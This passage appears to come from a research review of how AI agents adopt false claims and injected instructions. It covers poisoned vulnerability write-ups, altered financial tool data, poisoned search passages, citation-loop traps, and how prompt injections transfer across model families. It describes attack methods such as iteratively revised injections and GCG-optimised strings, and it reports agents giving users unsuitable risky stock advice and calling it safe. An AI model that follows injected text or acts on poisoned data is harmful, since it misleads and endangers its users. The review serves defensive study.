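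When there was one true claim and one false claim, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. When there were three or more false claims and one true claim, it gave only the false answer in 42% of tests, although by subtraction there were at most 32 such tests.

The four models Li and colleagues used behaved almost identically when only the false claim was available, but very differently when a true claim was available too. With both claims available, Qwen3.5-9B gave the false answer, alone or with the true one, in 60% of tests, compared with 43% for Gemma 3 12B, 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16% for Claude Opus 5. The first three are small models, so these differences may have more to do with size than with family. Still, models seem to behave most alike when they have no competing evidence to weigh, as Park and colleagues also report.

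Part of the 97% to 99% is expected, because a model that must answer from a memory containing one relevant claim is supposed to repeat that claim. On the practice challenges, Park and colleagues' agents could instead ignore the write-up and work from the source code.

Agents are very likely to adopt a false claim when it is the only account they can find, but they also adopt false claims when true sources are available. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) found that one false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the agent could also access true articles. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested could also search the web, yet a single misleading document was often enough to sway them.

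Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search access all classified as misleading. Three of these models then ran the research agents. They could identify the documents as misleading when asked to check them, but often adopted the documents' conclusions when asked to write a report. The Verification Boundary describes what an agent is able to check, which may be more than it does check.

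According to Park and colleagues, none of their agents tried the extra steps needed to check the L3 claims, such as looking up the exact version of a component or running a test. The agents may therefore have been able to check some L3 claims if they had tried.

### How far the data support the explanation

Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly according to whether the agent adopted the claim. They put Redis at L2 because Opus 4.6 rejected its claim. If the model had also rejected the OpenSSL claim, they would presumably have moved OpenSSL to L2 as well, and the L3 result would have been 6 of 6. Complete adoption at L3 was therefore almost guaranteed, so the 7 of 7 result accurately describes what happened but does not confirm a prediction.

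Grouping the vulnerabilities by how well documented they are is less prone to this problem, and the comparison is then between 0 of 3 and 7 of 8. These samples are tiny. The exact 95% interval, which is the range of true rates compatible with a result, extends up to 71% for 0 of 3, down to 59% for 7 of 7, and down to 47% for 7 of 8.

Although these intervals overlap, the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 rejected four of the eleven false claims. If those four had been a random selection, they would have included all three claims about well-documented vulnerabilities in only 8 of 330 possible combinations, or 2.4%. This is reasonable support for the word "systematic" but weaker support for the proposed cause, because the well-documented vulnerabilities are also older and more famous, and the false claims differ in other ways besides how easily an agent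 could check them.

The 23 cross-model results come from only nine items. If all 23 were independent, the same kind of interval would put the true adoption rate above 85%. If we count each item only once, it puts the rate above 66%. We also cannot conclude from these results that the models agree on which claims to adopt. When two models adopt every claim, their overlap is what their base rates imply, so the lift is 1 and kappa is undefined. Measuring agreement requires items that at least one of the models rejects.

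The best evidence of a pattern is therefore that agents adopted claims they could not check and rejected claims that the source code contradicted. But the researchers developed the write-ups through pilot rounds, in which they learned what kind of document worked, so the adoption rate may be much higher than for an ordinary mistaken write-up. The pilots also suggested the hypothesis, since claims about runtime behaviour were prominent among those that agents adopted. The successful documents also shared features of presentation, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the writing.

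Evidence on whether a false document's presentation affects adoption is mixed. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), single models answered questions after reading a passage. A relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. An irrelevant one changed it by at most 6 points, with one exception, and the rhetorical style of the falsehood made little difference. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, however, changing only the type of publication that a document resembled changed average adoption by 23.5 points. A lack of evidence probably doesn't fully explain this effect, since the agents could run the same searches whatever the document looked like.

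Practice challenge dh-47 involved a false claim about how the SQLite database records changes. The agent adopted the claim when the researchers supplied the write-up directly, but rejected it in the full pipeline. Other retrieved write-ups may have given the agent something to compare the claim with, which would fit the idea of information monopoly. A single reversal could also be chance variation between runs. Results from direct supply may overstate how often an agent would adopt the same claim in normal use. All the results also come from one agent design, and a different retriever or set of tools might change what the agent can check.

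### What the countermeasures reveal about the cause

Park and colleagues tested two countermeasures, which also help explain why agents adopt false claims. One, verification prompting, instructs the agent to separate claims it can verify using the available files from claims it cannot. They tested it on five challenges, including dh-47, whose false claims concerned runtime behaviour. Adoption fell from 100% on all five without the prompt to 0% on four and about 0% on the fifth with it. When prompted, the agent marked the claims as unverified and went back to a strategy based on the source code.

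The prompt gave the agent no new evidence to refute the claims, yet the agent stopped relying on them. Adoption must therefore depend partly on the agent's default of acting on any claim it has no reason to reject, and not only on a lack of counter-evidence. That default is sensible when most write-ups are honest, and it is easier to change than the supply of evidence. An agent can decline to build its strategy on a claim it finds plausible, even if it is, as Park and colleagues write, "effectively forced to treat as plausible" whatever it can't challenge.

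Verification prompting did much less in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They told research agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until corroborated, and to support important claims with primary or independent sources. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, adoption was 20–58%. On one model, Intern-S1-Pro, combining the two measures left adoption at 62%, slightly worse than either alone. The checking agent searched the same pool of documents, including the misleading ones, and may have retrieved them again and accepted their claims.

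The most likely reason for the difference is that Park and colleagues' agents still had the source code, which contained the real flaw, once they set the write-up aside. A research agent that distrusts one web page has only other web pages to check. Park and colleagues acknowledge that where no better evidence exists, the prompt can make an agent more cautious but can't supply the right answer. The two results may also be closer than they look, because 0 of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 52% if each challenge counts as one observation.

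The other countermeasure, retrieving several sources and comparing them, substantially reduced adoption when correct documents were available but failed under an information monopoly. This supports the idea that competing evidence caused the reduction. If agents merely paid less attention to each document as the number grew, extra documents without the correct information should have helped too.

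Extra sources do not guarantee that a claim is true, however. Li and colleagues tested rules for deciding which claims a shared memory should accept. One rule required two independent sources and used perfect information about which sources had copied from others. It blocked every false claim whose second source was a copy, but it accepted 95% of false claims that had a second independent source, compared with 90% of true claims.

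Caution can also lead an agent to reject true information. Under versions of the same rule that relied on guesses about which sources were copies, agents accepted 12% to 31% of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% of true ones. Verification prompting could have a similar effect. Park and colleagues used false claims in all five tests of the prompt, so the tests can't show whether the agent would also have discarded accurate information it couldn't check, which someone using an agent on a newly disclosed vulnerability would need.

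### What a pre-registered test would look like

Li and colleagues took some of the steps of a pre-registered study, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, materials and analysis plan before collecting data. They froze the test set for the non-interactive half of their benchmark before evaluating anything on it, named six comparisons in advance, and said that all other analyses would be descriptive.

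For the Verification Boundary, the most important step would be to record each claim's level for each model before that model reads the poisoned document. People who had seen none of the agents' results could judge whether the supplied files settle each claim. To measure *K*, the researchers could ask each model about the relevant fact several times without any documents. Shah and Ozgur used a similar check to remove questions that GPT-5 could already answer.

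The most informative experiment would have each agent do a task twice with the same write-up, once with a file that settles whether the write-up's claim is true and once with an irrelevant file of the same length. Everything else would stay the same, so persuasive wording could not explain a difference in adoption. Each task would also need a version in which the claim is true, to show whether an agent that rejects false claims can distinguish them from true ones or simply rejects both.

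There should be many more claims, and none should come from pilots on the models under test. Even if agents adopted every L3 claim, it would take 36 claims to put the lower end of the 95% interval above 90%. Each combination of model and claim would need repeated runs, along with clean runs.

The plan would also have to state which results would count against the theory. One would be that an agent adopts a claim just as often when the file that refutes it is present. Another would be that a model answers the factual question correctly on its own but then adopts the false version from a write-up. If newer models began rejecting L3 claims without knowing more about them, something other than a larger *K* would have to explain the improvement.

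## Do agents accept false tool results and search results in the same way?

Agents have accepted false information at very different rates depending on whether all the tool data was false, some of the search results were false, or only one result in a run was false. An agent can treat a stranger's write-up as one opinion among others, but a tool result carries more authority because the agent requested it in order to use it. If a market-data service gives a stock a risk score of 1, an agent would normally use that score. Search results fall somewhere in between, since the agent requested them but strangers wrote them.

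### Financial advice from altered data

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose data tools returned false figures throughout a conversation. The agent played the adviser in dialogues from *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a benchmark for stock recommendations, with ten users and 23 turns per user. In every turn, the agent could call a market-data tool, a news tool and a tool that showed what it had stored about the user, and then it gave a ranked list of stocks.

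Each model went through every dialogue twice, once with the original data and once with altered data. The altered data reversed the five-point risk scale by replacing each score *r* with 6 − *r*, so Tesla went from 5 (the riskiest) to 1. Wu and colleagues changed other figures to match, for instance by multiplying the volatility of high-risk stocks by 0.3 and doubling that of low-risk ones. They also added a leveraged fund with a falsely low risk score and headlines that presented speculative stocks as defensive.

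The March 2026 version of the study covered seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several smaller open models. A later version, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight. When given altered data, all eight recommended stocks too risky for the user's stated profile in 65% to 99% of turns, depending on the model. Over 1,840 turns, 80% of the risk scores the agents cited repeated the altered value exactly.

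Many of the violations behind the 65–99% figure would probably have happened without the altered data. A turn counts as a violation if even one listed stock exceeds the user's risk limit, and in the March version this happened in 46–78% of turns with the original data, compared with 65–93% with the altered data. The repeated risk scores are stronger evidence of uptake. Quoting a false value isn't uptake in itself, but these agents used the values to justify their recommendations and almost never objected to them.

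A direct comparison of the two lists avoids the problem of the high clean rate. Wu and colleagues score the difference as

$$D = 0.7\,\tau + 0.3\,J$$

where τ measures how often the two lists put a pair of stocks in opposite order, and *J* is the share of all stocks on either list that are not on both. Identical lists score 0. An alteration that moved each risk score by at most one point gave a *D* of 0.233, which was 61% of the effect of the full reversal. False headlines alone, with every number left intact, gave 0.176. So the agents' lists changed even when the false data was fairly subtle.

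The false data hardly changed NDCG, the usual measure of recommendation quality. NDCG rewards an agent for putting highly rated stocks near the top of its list, and the ratings are the same for every user, so replacing Verizon with Amazon on a cautious investor's list barely lowers the score. The average ratio of the score with false data to the score with clean data was about 1.0, and a developer who tracked only NDCG would have concluded that the false data did no harm. When Wu and colleagues gave no credit for stocks above the user's risk limit, the ratio fell to between 0.51 and 0.74.

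### Current data and stored memory

A false risk score can influence a recommendation in the turn when the agent reads it, or in a later turn if it changed what the agent stored about the user. In this experiment, the memory held only risk tolerance, goals, constraints and up to five recently recommended stocks. Each turn began with an otherwise empty context, so nothing else carried over between turns.

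To isolate the effect of the current data, Wu and colleagues compare lists produced from the same memory:

$$\text{INFO}_t = D\big(\hat{y}_t(A{=}1, M{=}m_0),\; \hat{y}_t(A{=}0, M{=}m_0)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the list at turn *t*, *A* is 1 for altered data and 0 for original data, and $m_0$ is the memory from the clean run. They attribute the rest of the total difference to memory. In practice, they estimate the quantity from turns in which the two runs happened to have identical memories, and acknowledge that such turns may not be typical.

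*Sell Me This Stock* also tested the two routes, current data and memory, separately. With only the current data altered, the agents broke the risk limit in 94.8% of turns, compared with 92.6% when the alteration could also spread through memory. The paper therefore calls the damage "not memory-driven". That is true of the violations, but they are so frequent that any added effect of memory would be hard to see. Corrupted memory alone still changed the ranked lists 49% as much as the full alteration did, so both routes affect what the agent recommends.

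None of the agents in the March version questioned the data in any of 1,563 altered turns, and none corrected itself over the 23 turns. The design partly explains the lack of correction, because the agent started each turn without its earlier tool results or reasoning and then received more altered data. The later version reports a few detections, in about 2% of turns for Claude Sonnet, but they didn't change the recommendations. Some models also described the risky stocks in terms of safety, Qwen2.5-7B in 14% of turns and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69%.

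In one test in *Sell Me This Stock*, a frontier model checked the tool's figures against its own knowledge of the stocks. It flagged the tampering in 99–100% of turns, yet its recommendations were no more suitable overall. This result fits poorly with the Verification Boundary, which predicts that agents will often reject a claim when they know enough to refute it. Verification prompting worked far better for Park and colleagues, whose agents could check claims against the source code. The financial agents had no second source of risk scores, and when told to check their work, they consulted the same altered data.

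These results show that false data affects every model tested, but not that the models fail on the same turns. In the March version, susceptibility within every model ranged from near zero for some users to severe for others. If the same users were vulnerable on every model, that would be evidence of consistency, but the scoring rule would account for part of the pattern. Users with a low risk tolerance have a limit of 2, while those with a high tolerance have a limit of 5, the top of the scale for ordinary stocks. Only the added fund, to which the researchers assigned a true risk of 9, can exceed the higher limit. Two models could therefore give unsuitable advice to the same users simply because almost no recommendation counts as unsuitable for users with a high tolerance.

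### Search results with some poisoned passages

The financial agents received altered data from every call to the market tool. Search engines more often return a mix of poisoned and clean results, and Zhan and colleagues varied the proportions. In their fact-checking experiment with 150 claims, five agents each received ten retrieved passages, of which one, three or five were poisoned, and judged whether a claim was true. Together with the experiment on the network of invented papers, the study covers more than 11,000 runs.

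The drift rate is the share of verdicts that are wrong, excluding runs in which the agent declined to give one. It averaged 7.9% without poison, 40.2% with one poisoned passage in ten, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The first poisoned passage caused most of the increase, and going from three to five added only 2.1 percentage points.

In a separate set of runs, Zhan and colleagues kept the false content but changed its style. A neutral style like that of a news agency produced the most drift (54.8%), ahead of a formal academic style with citations (42.4%) and a vague, hedged style resembling rumour (36.9%). The results for each agent, in per cent, were as follows:

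| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| 1 passage in 10 | 37.3 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 71.1 | 34.7 |
| 3 passages in 10 | 54.7 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 50.7 |
| 5 passages in 10 | 58.0 | 36.2 | 55.3 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| News style | 58.7 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 53.7 |
| Academic style | 46.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 66.3 | 44.0 |
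| Rumour style | 38.7 | 21.5 | 37.3 | 56.9 | 36.7 |

All five agents adopted false documents in news style most often. Academic style came second for four of them and tied with rumour for Llama. The gap between news style and rumour was also similar across agents, at 14 to 20 percentage points, even though Claude's overall adoption rate was far below Qwen's. This is the clearest pattern in the study, and it agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the type of publication a false document resembles affects whether agents adopt it.

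The agents responded less uniformly to the share of poisoned passages. All five drifted least with one poisoned passage, but only GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek drifted most with five. Claude and Llama drifted most with three. Each figure is based on about 150 runs (fewer for Qwen, which had many technical errors), so the margin of error is roughly eight points either way. The drops between three and five passages, seven points for Claude and three for Llama, may well be due to chance.

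Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made agents wary of persuasive writing but not of plainly stated facts, though they did not test this. Alternatively, Gemini 2.5, the model family that produced all the poisoned text, may have written better false news reports than false academic prose. In that case, the five agents would agree because they read the same texts.

The averages also don't show whether the agents were wrong about the same claims. With three poisoned passages, GPT-4o gave about 82 wrong verdicts and Llama about 88. If both judged all 150 claims, they could have shared anywhere from about 20 to 82 errors, and chance alone would produce about 48.

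A smaller experiment in the same study compared hedged and confident wording of the same claim, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". On average, agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of hedged true claims and 6.8% of confident ones, while the wording made little difference to how often they accepted false claims (43.1% and 45.7%). Zhan and colleagues call the higher rejection rate for hedged true claims the "Punishment of Honesty", but it was not consistent across agents. GPT-4o and Claude each made the same number of errors on true claims with either wording, while the error rates of Llama and DeepSeek were each 20 percentage points higher when the claim was hedged. The published percentages appear to be based on about 15 claims, in which case the 20-point difference is three claims per agent.

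### False beliefs and navigational traps

In Zhan and colleagues' other experiment, an agent follows references through a network of 9,878 genuine papers, to which the researchers added fake ones that cite each other in a loop of two, three or five steps. The entry rate is the share of runs in which the agent visits a fake paper, whether or not the paper convinces it of anything. Agents had a budget of ten tool calls, and those that were trapped spent between 44% and 73% of their steps on fakes.

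The published rates give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that "resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other". If that is right, an agent that checks claims carefully might be more likely to follow every reference and get lost.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts, 5 in 10 passages poisoned | Entered the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
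| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |

Claude was the most resistant to both attacks and Qwen the least. GPT-4o and DeepSeek ranked between them, but in a different order for each attack. If anything, this suggests that agents more vulnerable to one attack are also more vulnerable to the other. Llama, with 55.3% wrong verdicts and an entry rate of 5.6%, would fit the claim of a trade-off, but it seldom read enough to count as tested. The other four agents are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

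There is better support for a weaker claim, that the two attacks work for different reasons. Zhan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict which false passages would succeed from features of their text, then tested it on traps. They also trained a model on traps and tested it on false passages. The predictions scored between 0.55 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The text features that help a false claim succeed therefore predict very poorly whether an agent will enter a trap. This result is compatible with some agents being generally more careful than others.

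### One false result in an otherwise honest run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* tests whether an agent can recover from a single faulty tool result. It uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The experiment starts with runs in which an agent answered correctly. It replaces one tool result on which the answer depended with one of six kinds of faulty result, then lets the agent continue with unaltered tools.

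Across 3,175 such runs with three models, 87.5% of those judged still ended in the correct answer. In 54.8%, the agent reached it without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually didn't notice evidence that was wrong and well written. Recovery varied most by model, with GPT-4.1 recovering in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

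When an agent recovers from a false result without mentioning the conflict, the reason is hard to determine. The agent may have detected the conflict, or a later search result may have replaced the false one without the agent comparing the two. It may also have memorized the answer in training, since HotpotQA dates from 2018 and its questions are probably in the training data. Only some of these mechanisms would protect an agent on a new question. Failures are also ambiguous, because an agent that succeeded once might fail a second time even without a false result.

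Evidence the agent already has can protect it in a similar way. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before it called a tool that returned a false result. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). The tools' errors were accidental, so deliberately misleading results might have a larger effect. In another test, a tool result falsely stated that an object in the image was absent. The agent's belief that the object was present fell sharply, and a prompt to be sceptical only partly restored it.

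*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that tool evidence can correct a weakly held belief but can also overwrite a strong and correct one. The harm was concentrated in cases where the model's own answer was already better supported than the tool's was likely to be, so an agent that weighed the two properly would have kept its own answer.

Other benchmarks confirm that agents have the most trouble recovering from errors that look like normal results. *When Tools Fail* compares explicit tool failures with implicit ones, which give the agent no sign that anything went wrong. Nearly all models did worse with faulty tools, and performance fell most when the results were wrong in meaning but showed no sign of error. The paper attributes this to excessive trust in the results.

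Recovery is also less common in some settings than the HotpotQA figures suggest. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) estimates that a wrong parameter inserted into an agent's work has about a 0.62 probability of leading to a wrong final answer. This estimate depends heavily on the scoring method. Searching the agent's answer for the expected text agreed with human judgement barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.049), while a panel of three judge models reached a kappa of 0.432.

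### How much honest evidence the agent had

Taken together, the experiments suggest that uptake falls as more honest evidence becomes available to the agent.

| Study | False material | Evidence against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Market data and news in every turn | Only the model's own knowledge | 80% of cited risk scores repeated the false value (later version) |
| Zhan and colleagues | One to five of ten passages | The other passages and the model's knowledge | 40–58% wrong verdicts, against 8% without poison |
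| *ToolGate* | One wrong tool result | The image itself | 14% of correct answers became wrong |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | One altered tool result | Later honest results and the model's knowledge | 12.5% of judged runs ended in a wrong answer |

This matches the pattern in Li and colleagues' shared-memory experiment. But the comparison across these four studies is only suggestive, because no two of them name the same model, and repeating a risk score is easier than getting a factual question wrong. The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can tell that it has made a mistake, since a HotpotQA question has one right answer but many lists of stocks look reasonable.

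The studies differ in the amount of false material as well as the amount of honest evidence. The financial agents met false figures repeatedly, while the HotpotQA agents met a single false result. Only Zhan and colleagues varied the mixture within one experiment, but each added poisoned passage replaced another passage, so the two amounts still changed together. Their results also limit how much honest evidence can explain. Even with nine other passages, the agents gave wrong verdicts in 40% of cases, far more often than the HotpotQA agents failed. The nine passages may not have addressed the claim directly, or the agents may have given the false one too much weight.

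Li and colleagues also found that models behaved most alike when they had no competing evidence, but these experiments don't clearly show the same pattern. The financial agents' violation rates ranged from 65% to 99%, a spread of 34 points, while the HotpotQA recovery rates of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 differed by at most 27 points. But the financial agents already differed by 32 points with the original data, so much of their spread may reflect how well each model matched stocks to users rather than how readily it accepted false figures.

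## Do injected instructions that work on one model family work on others?

Injected instructions tell an agent what to do, unlike the false figures and passages in the experiments above, and developers train their models to ignore them. Because each developer does this training differently, model families could easily differ more in which injections they follow than in which false claims they accept. In TRAP, however, web agents clicked on largely the same items, though much of that agreement came from a shared tendency to click on buttons. Larger experiments from 2026 test whether families are also vulnerable to the same attacks written by people to beat real products, fail on the same tasks when the attacker can revise the injection for each model, and are vulnerable to the same strings that an algorithm optimised on a single model.

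### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues drew their attacks from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

In each scenario, an agent was partway through a harmless task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the participant wrote one piece of the text the agent would read. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, which a real attacker would rarely know. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the site disguised the models' names differently for each participant. Most models were each attacked by 130 to 160 participants, so differences in participant numbers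 are unlikely to explain the differences in attack success rate.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Claude and GPT models had the lowest rates. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues found evidence of shared weaknesses by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition and on two models that had not been in it. They had sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. Four models cannot process images, so they were tested on only 2,449 of the attacks.

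| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on at least 44% of tries on each of the other models, and at least half of them worked again on Opus. The attacks therefore lost little effectiveness on other developers' models, and may have worked better on some of them than on Opus.

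Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, also worked on 25–64% of tries against the more vulnerable models, most of which come from other developers. They worked at a similar rate when repeated on Qwen. They failed almost completely against the Claude models at the top of the ranking. A model's general resistance to attacks seems to have mattered much more than whether it came from the same family.

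There is slight evidence that attacks that work on Sonnet are more likely to work on Opus, which is in the same family. Opus fell for about 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole collection. At least 22 of those came from attacks on Opus itself and at least 16 from attacks on Sonnet, so at most about 30 of the 2,485 attacks from the other eleven models succeeded, or 1.2%. But Sonnet was also one of the most resistant models, so attacks that worked on it would tend to be strong regardless of family. Attacks that had worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, also in the same family, had a success rate of no more than 10% on Opus.

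### How this matrix differs from TRAP's

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities" in how models follow instructions. But, as with TRAP, it would be enough to explain the results if attacks ranked from weak to strong in the same order across models.

TRAP gave every model the same 630 items, so a single overlap determined the transfer rates in both directions between any two models. In the competition, Opus's row and Qwen's row contain different attacks, so the two rates are not linked in this way. The rows also differ in ways unrelated to attack strength.

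One such difference is the scenarios the attacks come from. Each scenario has at most nine attacks, so the 276 that worked on Qwen come from at least 31 scenarios. The 44 that worked on Opus come from at most 17: the 13 in the main rounds where an attack on Opus succeeded, and possibly the four from the pilot. Qwen's row therefore includes at least 14 scenarios in which no attack on Opus succeeded. Opus's row includes only scenarios in which even Opus could be led into the harmful action, so other models may fall for those attacks partly because the scenarios are easy for attackers.

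Participants could also reuse ideas. Someone who finds an attack that works on several models will naturally try it on the others. If it succeeds against Opus, it counts in Opus's row even though it was already known to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer rates.

Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so nobody could have adapted an attack to it, which makes it a partial check on transfer. The whole collection of attacks succeeded on it 16% of the time. The attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time, if the published range covers Gemini 3 Pro, as it appears to. This is good evidence of transfer to an unseen model, although attacks that had already worked on several models would be expected to do well on another.

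The 44 attacks are also a small sample, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, since the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of everything in the competition, and several of the 44 may be one person's variations of the same attack.

Almost every attack in the collection ran once on every model, so one could get a cleaner estimate of lift by using only these reruns and ignoring where each attack came from, as with TRAP. The estimate would still cover only attacks that had worked on at least one model, because nobody reran the roughly 263,000 failed attempts on other models.

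### Near-identical attacks on nine models

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for successful attacks with nearly the same text. They converted each attack into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four smaller groups each covered three to eight scenarios and five to nine models.

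An attack that needs only small changes to work on nine models can't depend on a quirk of one family. But these groups include only successes. Nine models and 21 scenarios make 189 combinations, and 63 successes can cover at most a third of them. Participants may have failed at the rest or never tried them. One participant wrote all the attacks in the largest group, and the same is true of three of the smaller ones, so the number of models and scenarios an attack worked on partly reflects one person's persistence.

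The researchers then sorted all the attempts into 27 broad strategies. ASR varied much less between strategies than between models, and 24 of the 27 strategies had an ASR between 3.0% and 4.3%. One strategy ranked among the top three for the Claude models, the GPT models and the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Another ranked in the top three for both Claude and GPT. The other top strategies for the open-weight models did not rank highly overall.

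The families therefore share at least one weakness, but also have some of their own. These rankings are rough. Participants chose which strategies to use, so a strategy may rank highly for a family because a skilled participant happened to favour it.

### Attacks revised for each model

The benchmark in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 38,675 attacked pages, of which 32,187 contain injections that a working browser agent found on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injected text and rewrote the rest of each of these pages to protect privacy.

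They then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks from the benchmark. Each agent first read the page with the original injection. If the attack failed, language models revised the injection based on the agent's response and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the rest of the page stayed the same. Some goals concerned only the agent's answer, while others required the agent to change something, such as a file or a setting. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

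| Agent | Original injection | After revision | After revision, answer goals | After revision, change goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
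| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The original injections rarely worked on any agent, and their success rates poorly predict what a persistent attacker can do. Only about 6 of them worked on Kimi K2, compared with 21 on Sonnet 5, but once the injections were revised, Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven agents and Sonnet 5 the least.

Some of the increase may come from making 64 attempts instead of one. An attack with a 4% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 64 attempts 93% of the time, which is about Flash-Lite's figure. But repetition alone can't explain the results for Kimi K2 or GPT-5.5. At their original rates, 64 attempts would succeed on at most about 32% and 27% of the tasks, far below the 95% and 65% in the table.

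The attacks eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.7%). If the agents' failures were independent, multiplying the seven revised rates would give an expected overlap of 12.4%, or about 127 tasks. Sonnet 5 failed on 314 tasks (30.66%), so the overlap could not have been larger than that. On about 90% of those 314 tasks, every other agent failed too.

Part of this overlap comes from the type of goal, since every agent was more vulnerable when the attacker only wanted to alter its answer. The published percentages imply 700 tasks with answer goals, 291 with change goals and 33 in neither group. Repeating the multiplication within each group and adding the results gives an expected overlap of about 182 tasks, or 18%, so the type of goal accounts for roughly a third of the excess over chance. The other hundred or so tasks must have something else in common,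 perhaps that the attacker's goal was close to what the user wanted.

The searches may not have been fully independent. The same three language models wrote the revisions for every agent, so a goal they were good at writing for would tend to succeed against every agent. Chen and colleagues also list a "transfer bank" among the search's fixed inputs. If it passed successful attacks from one agent to another, it would have increased the overlap.

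BrowseSafe++ also does not show whether any single text works across families. The text that hijacked Kimi K2 on a task may have been quite different from the one that hijacked Sonnet 5. The agents are consistent in which tasks an attacker can hijack, which is a weaker kind of consistency than following the same injected texts.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave the same unmodified injections to fifteen models. They asked each model to detect injections in one run and to carry out the user's task on the same page in another. The families looked quite different. Sonnet 5 both detected and followed injections on 19.7% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 12.7%, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

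Looser scoring may explain why these results differ from the competition's, in which Claude models did best. The judge in this test counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including adopting a tone or format that only the injection specified. Under the stricter rule, which required an injection to achieve the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of the 1,024 tasks. The Claude models may be more likely than the GPT models to follow the harmless parts of an injection.

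### Strings optimised on one model

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested attacks generated by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that needs access to a model's internal weights. GCG places a string of tokens around the attacker's request and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make the model more likely to comply. The finished strings mostly look like noise.

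The researchers optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in the AgentDojo simulator that CAISI also used, and then ran them unchanged on seven other models. They selected 20 combinations of user task and malicious goal for which the strings had worked on Qwen3-4B. Some strings were optimised for a single combination and others for many at once. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

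| Model | Single-task strings | Multi-task strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original model) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
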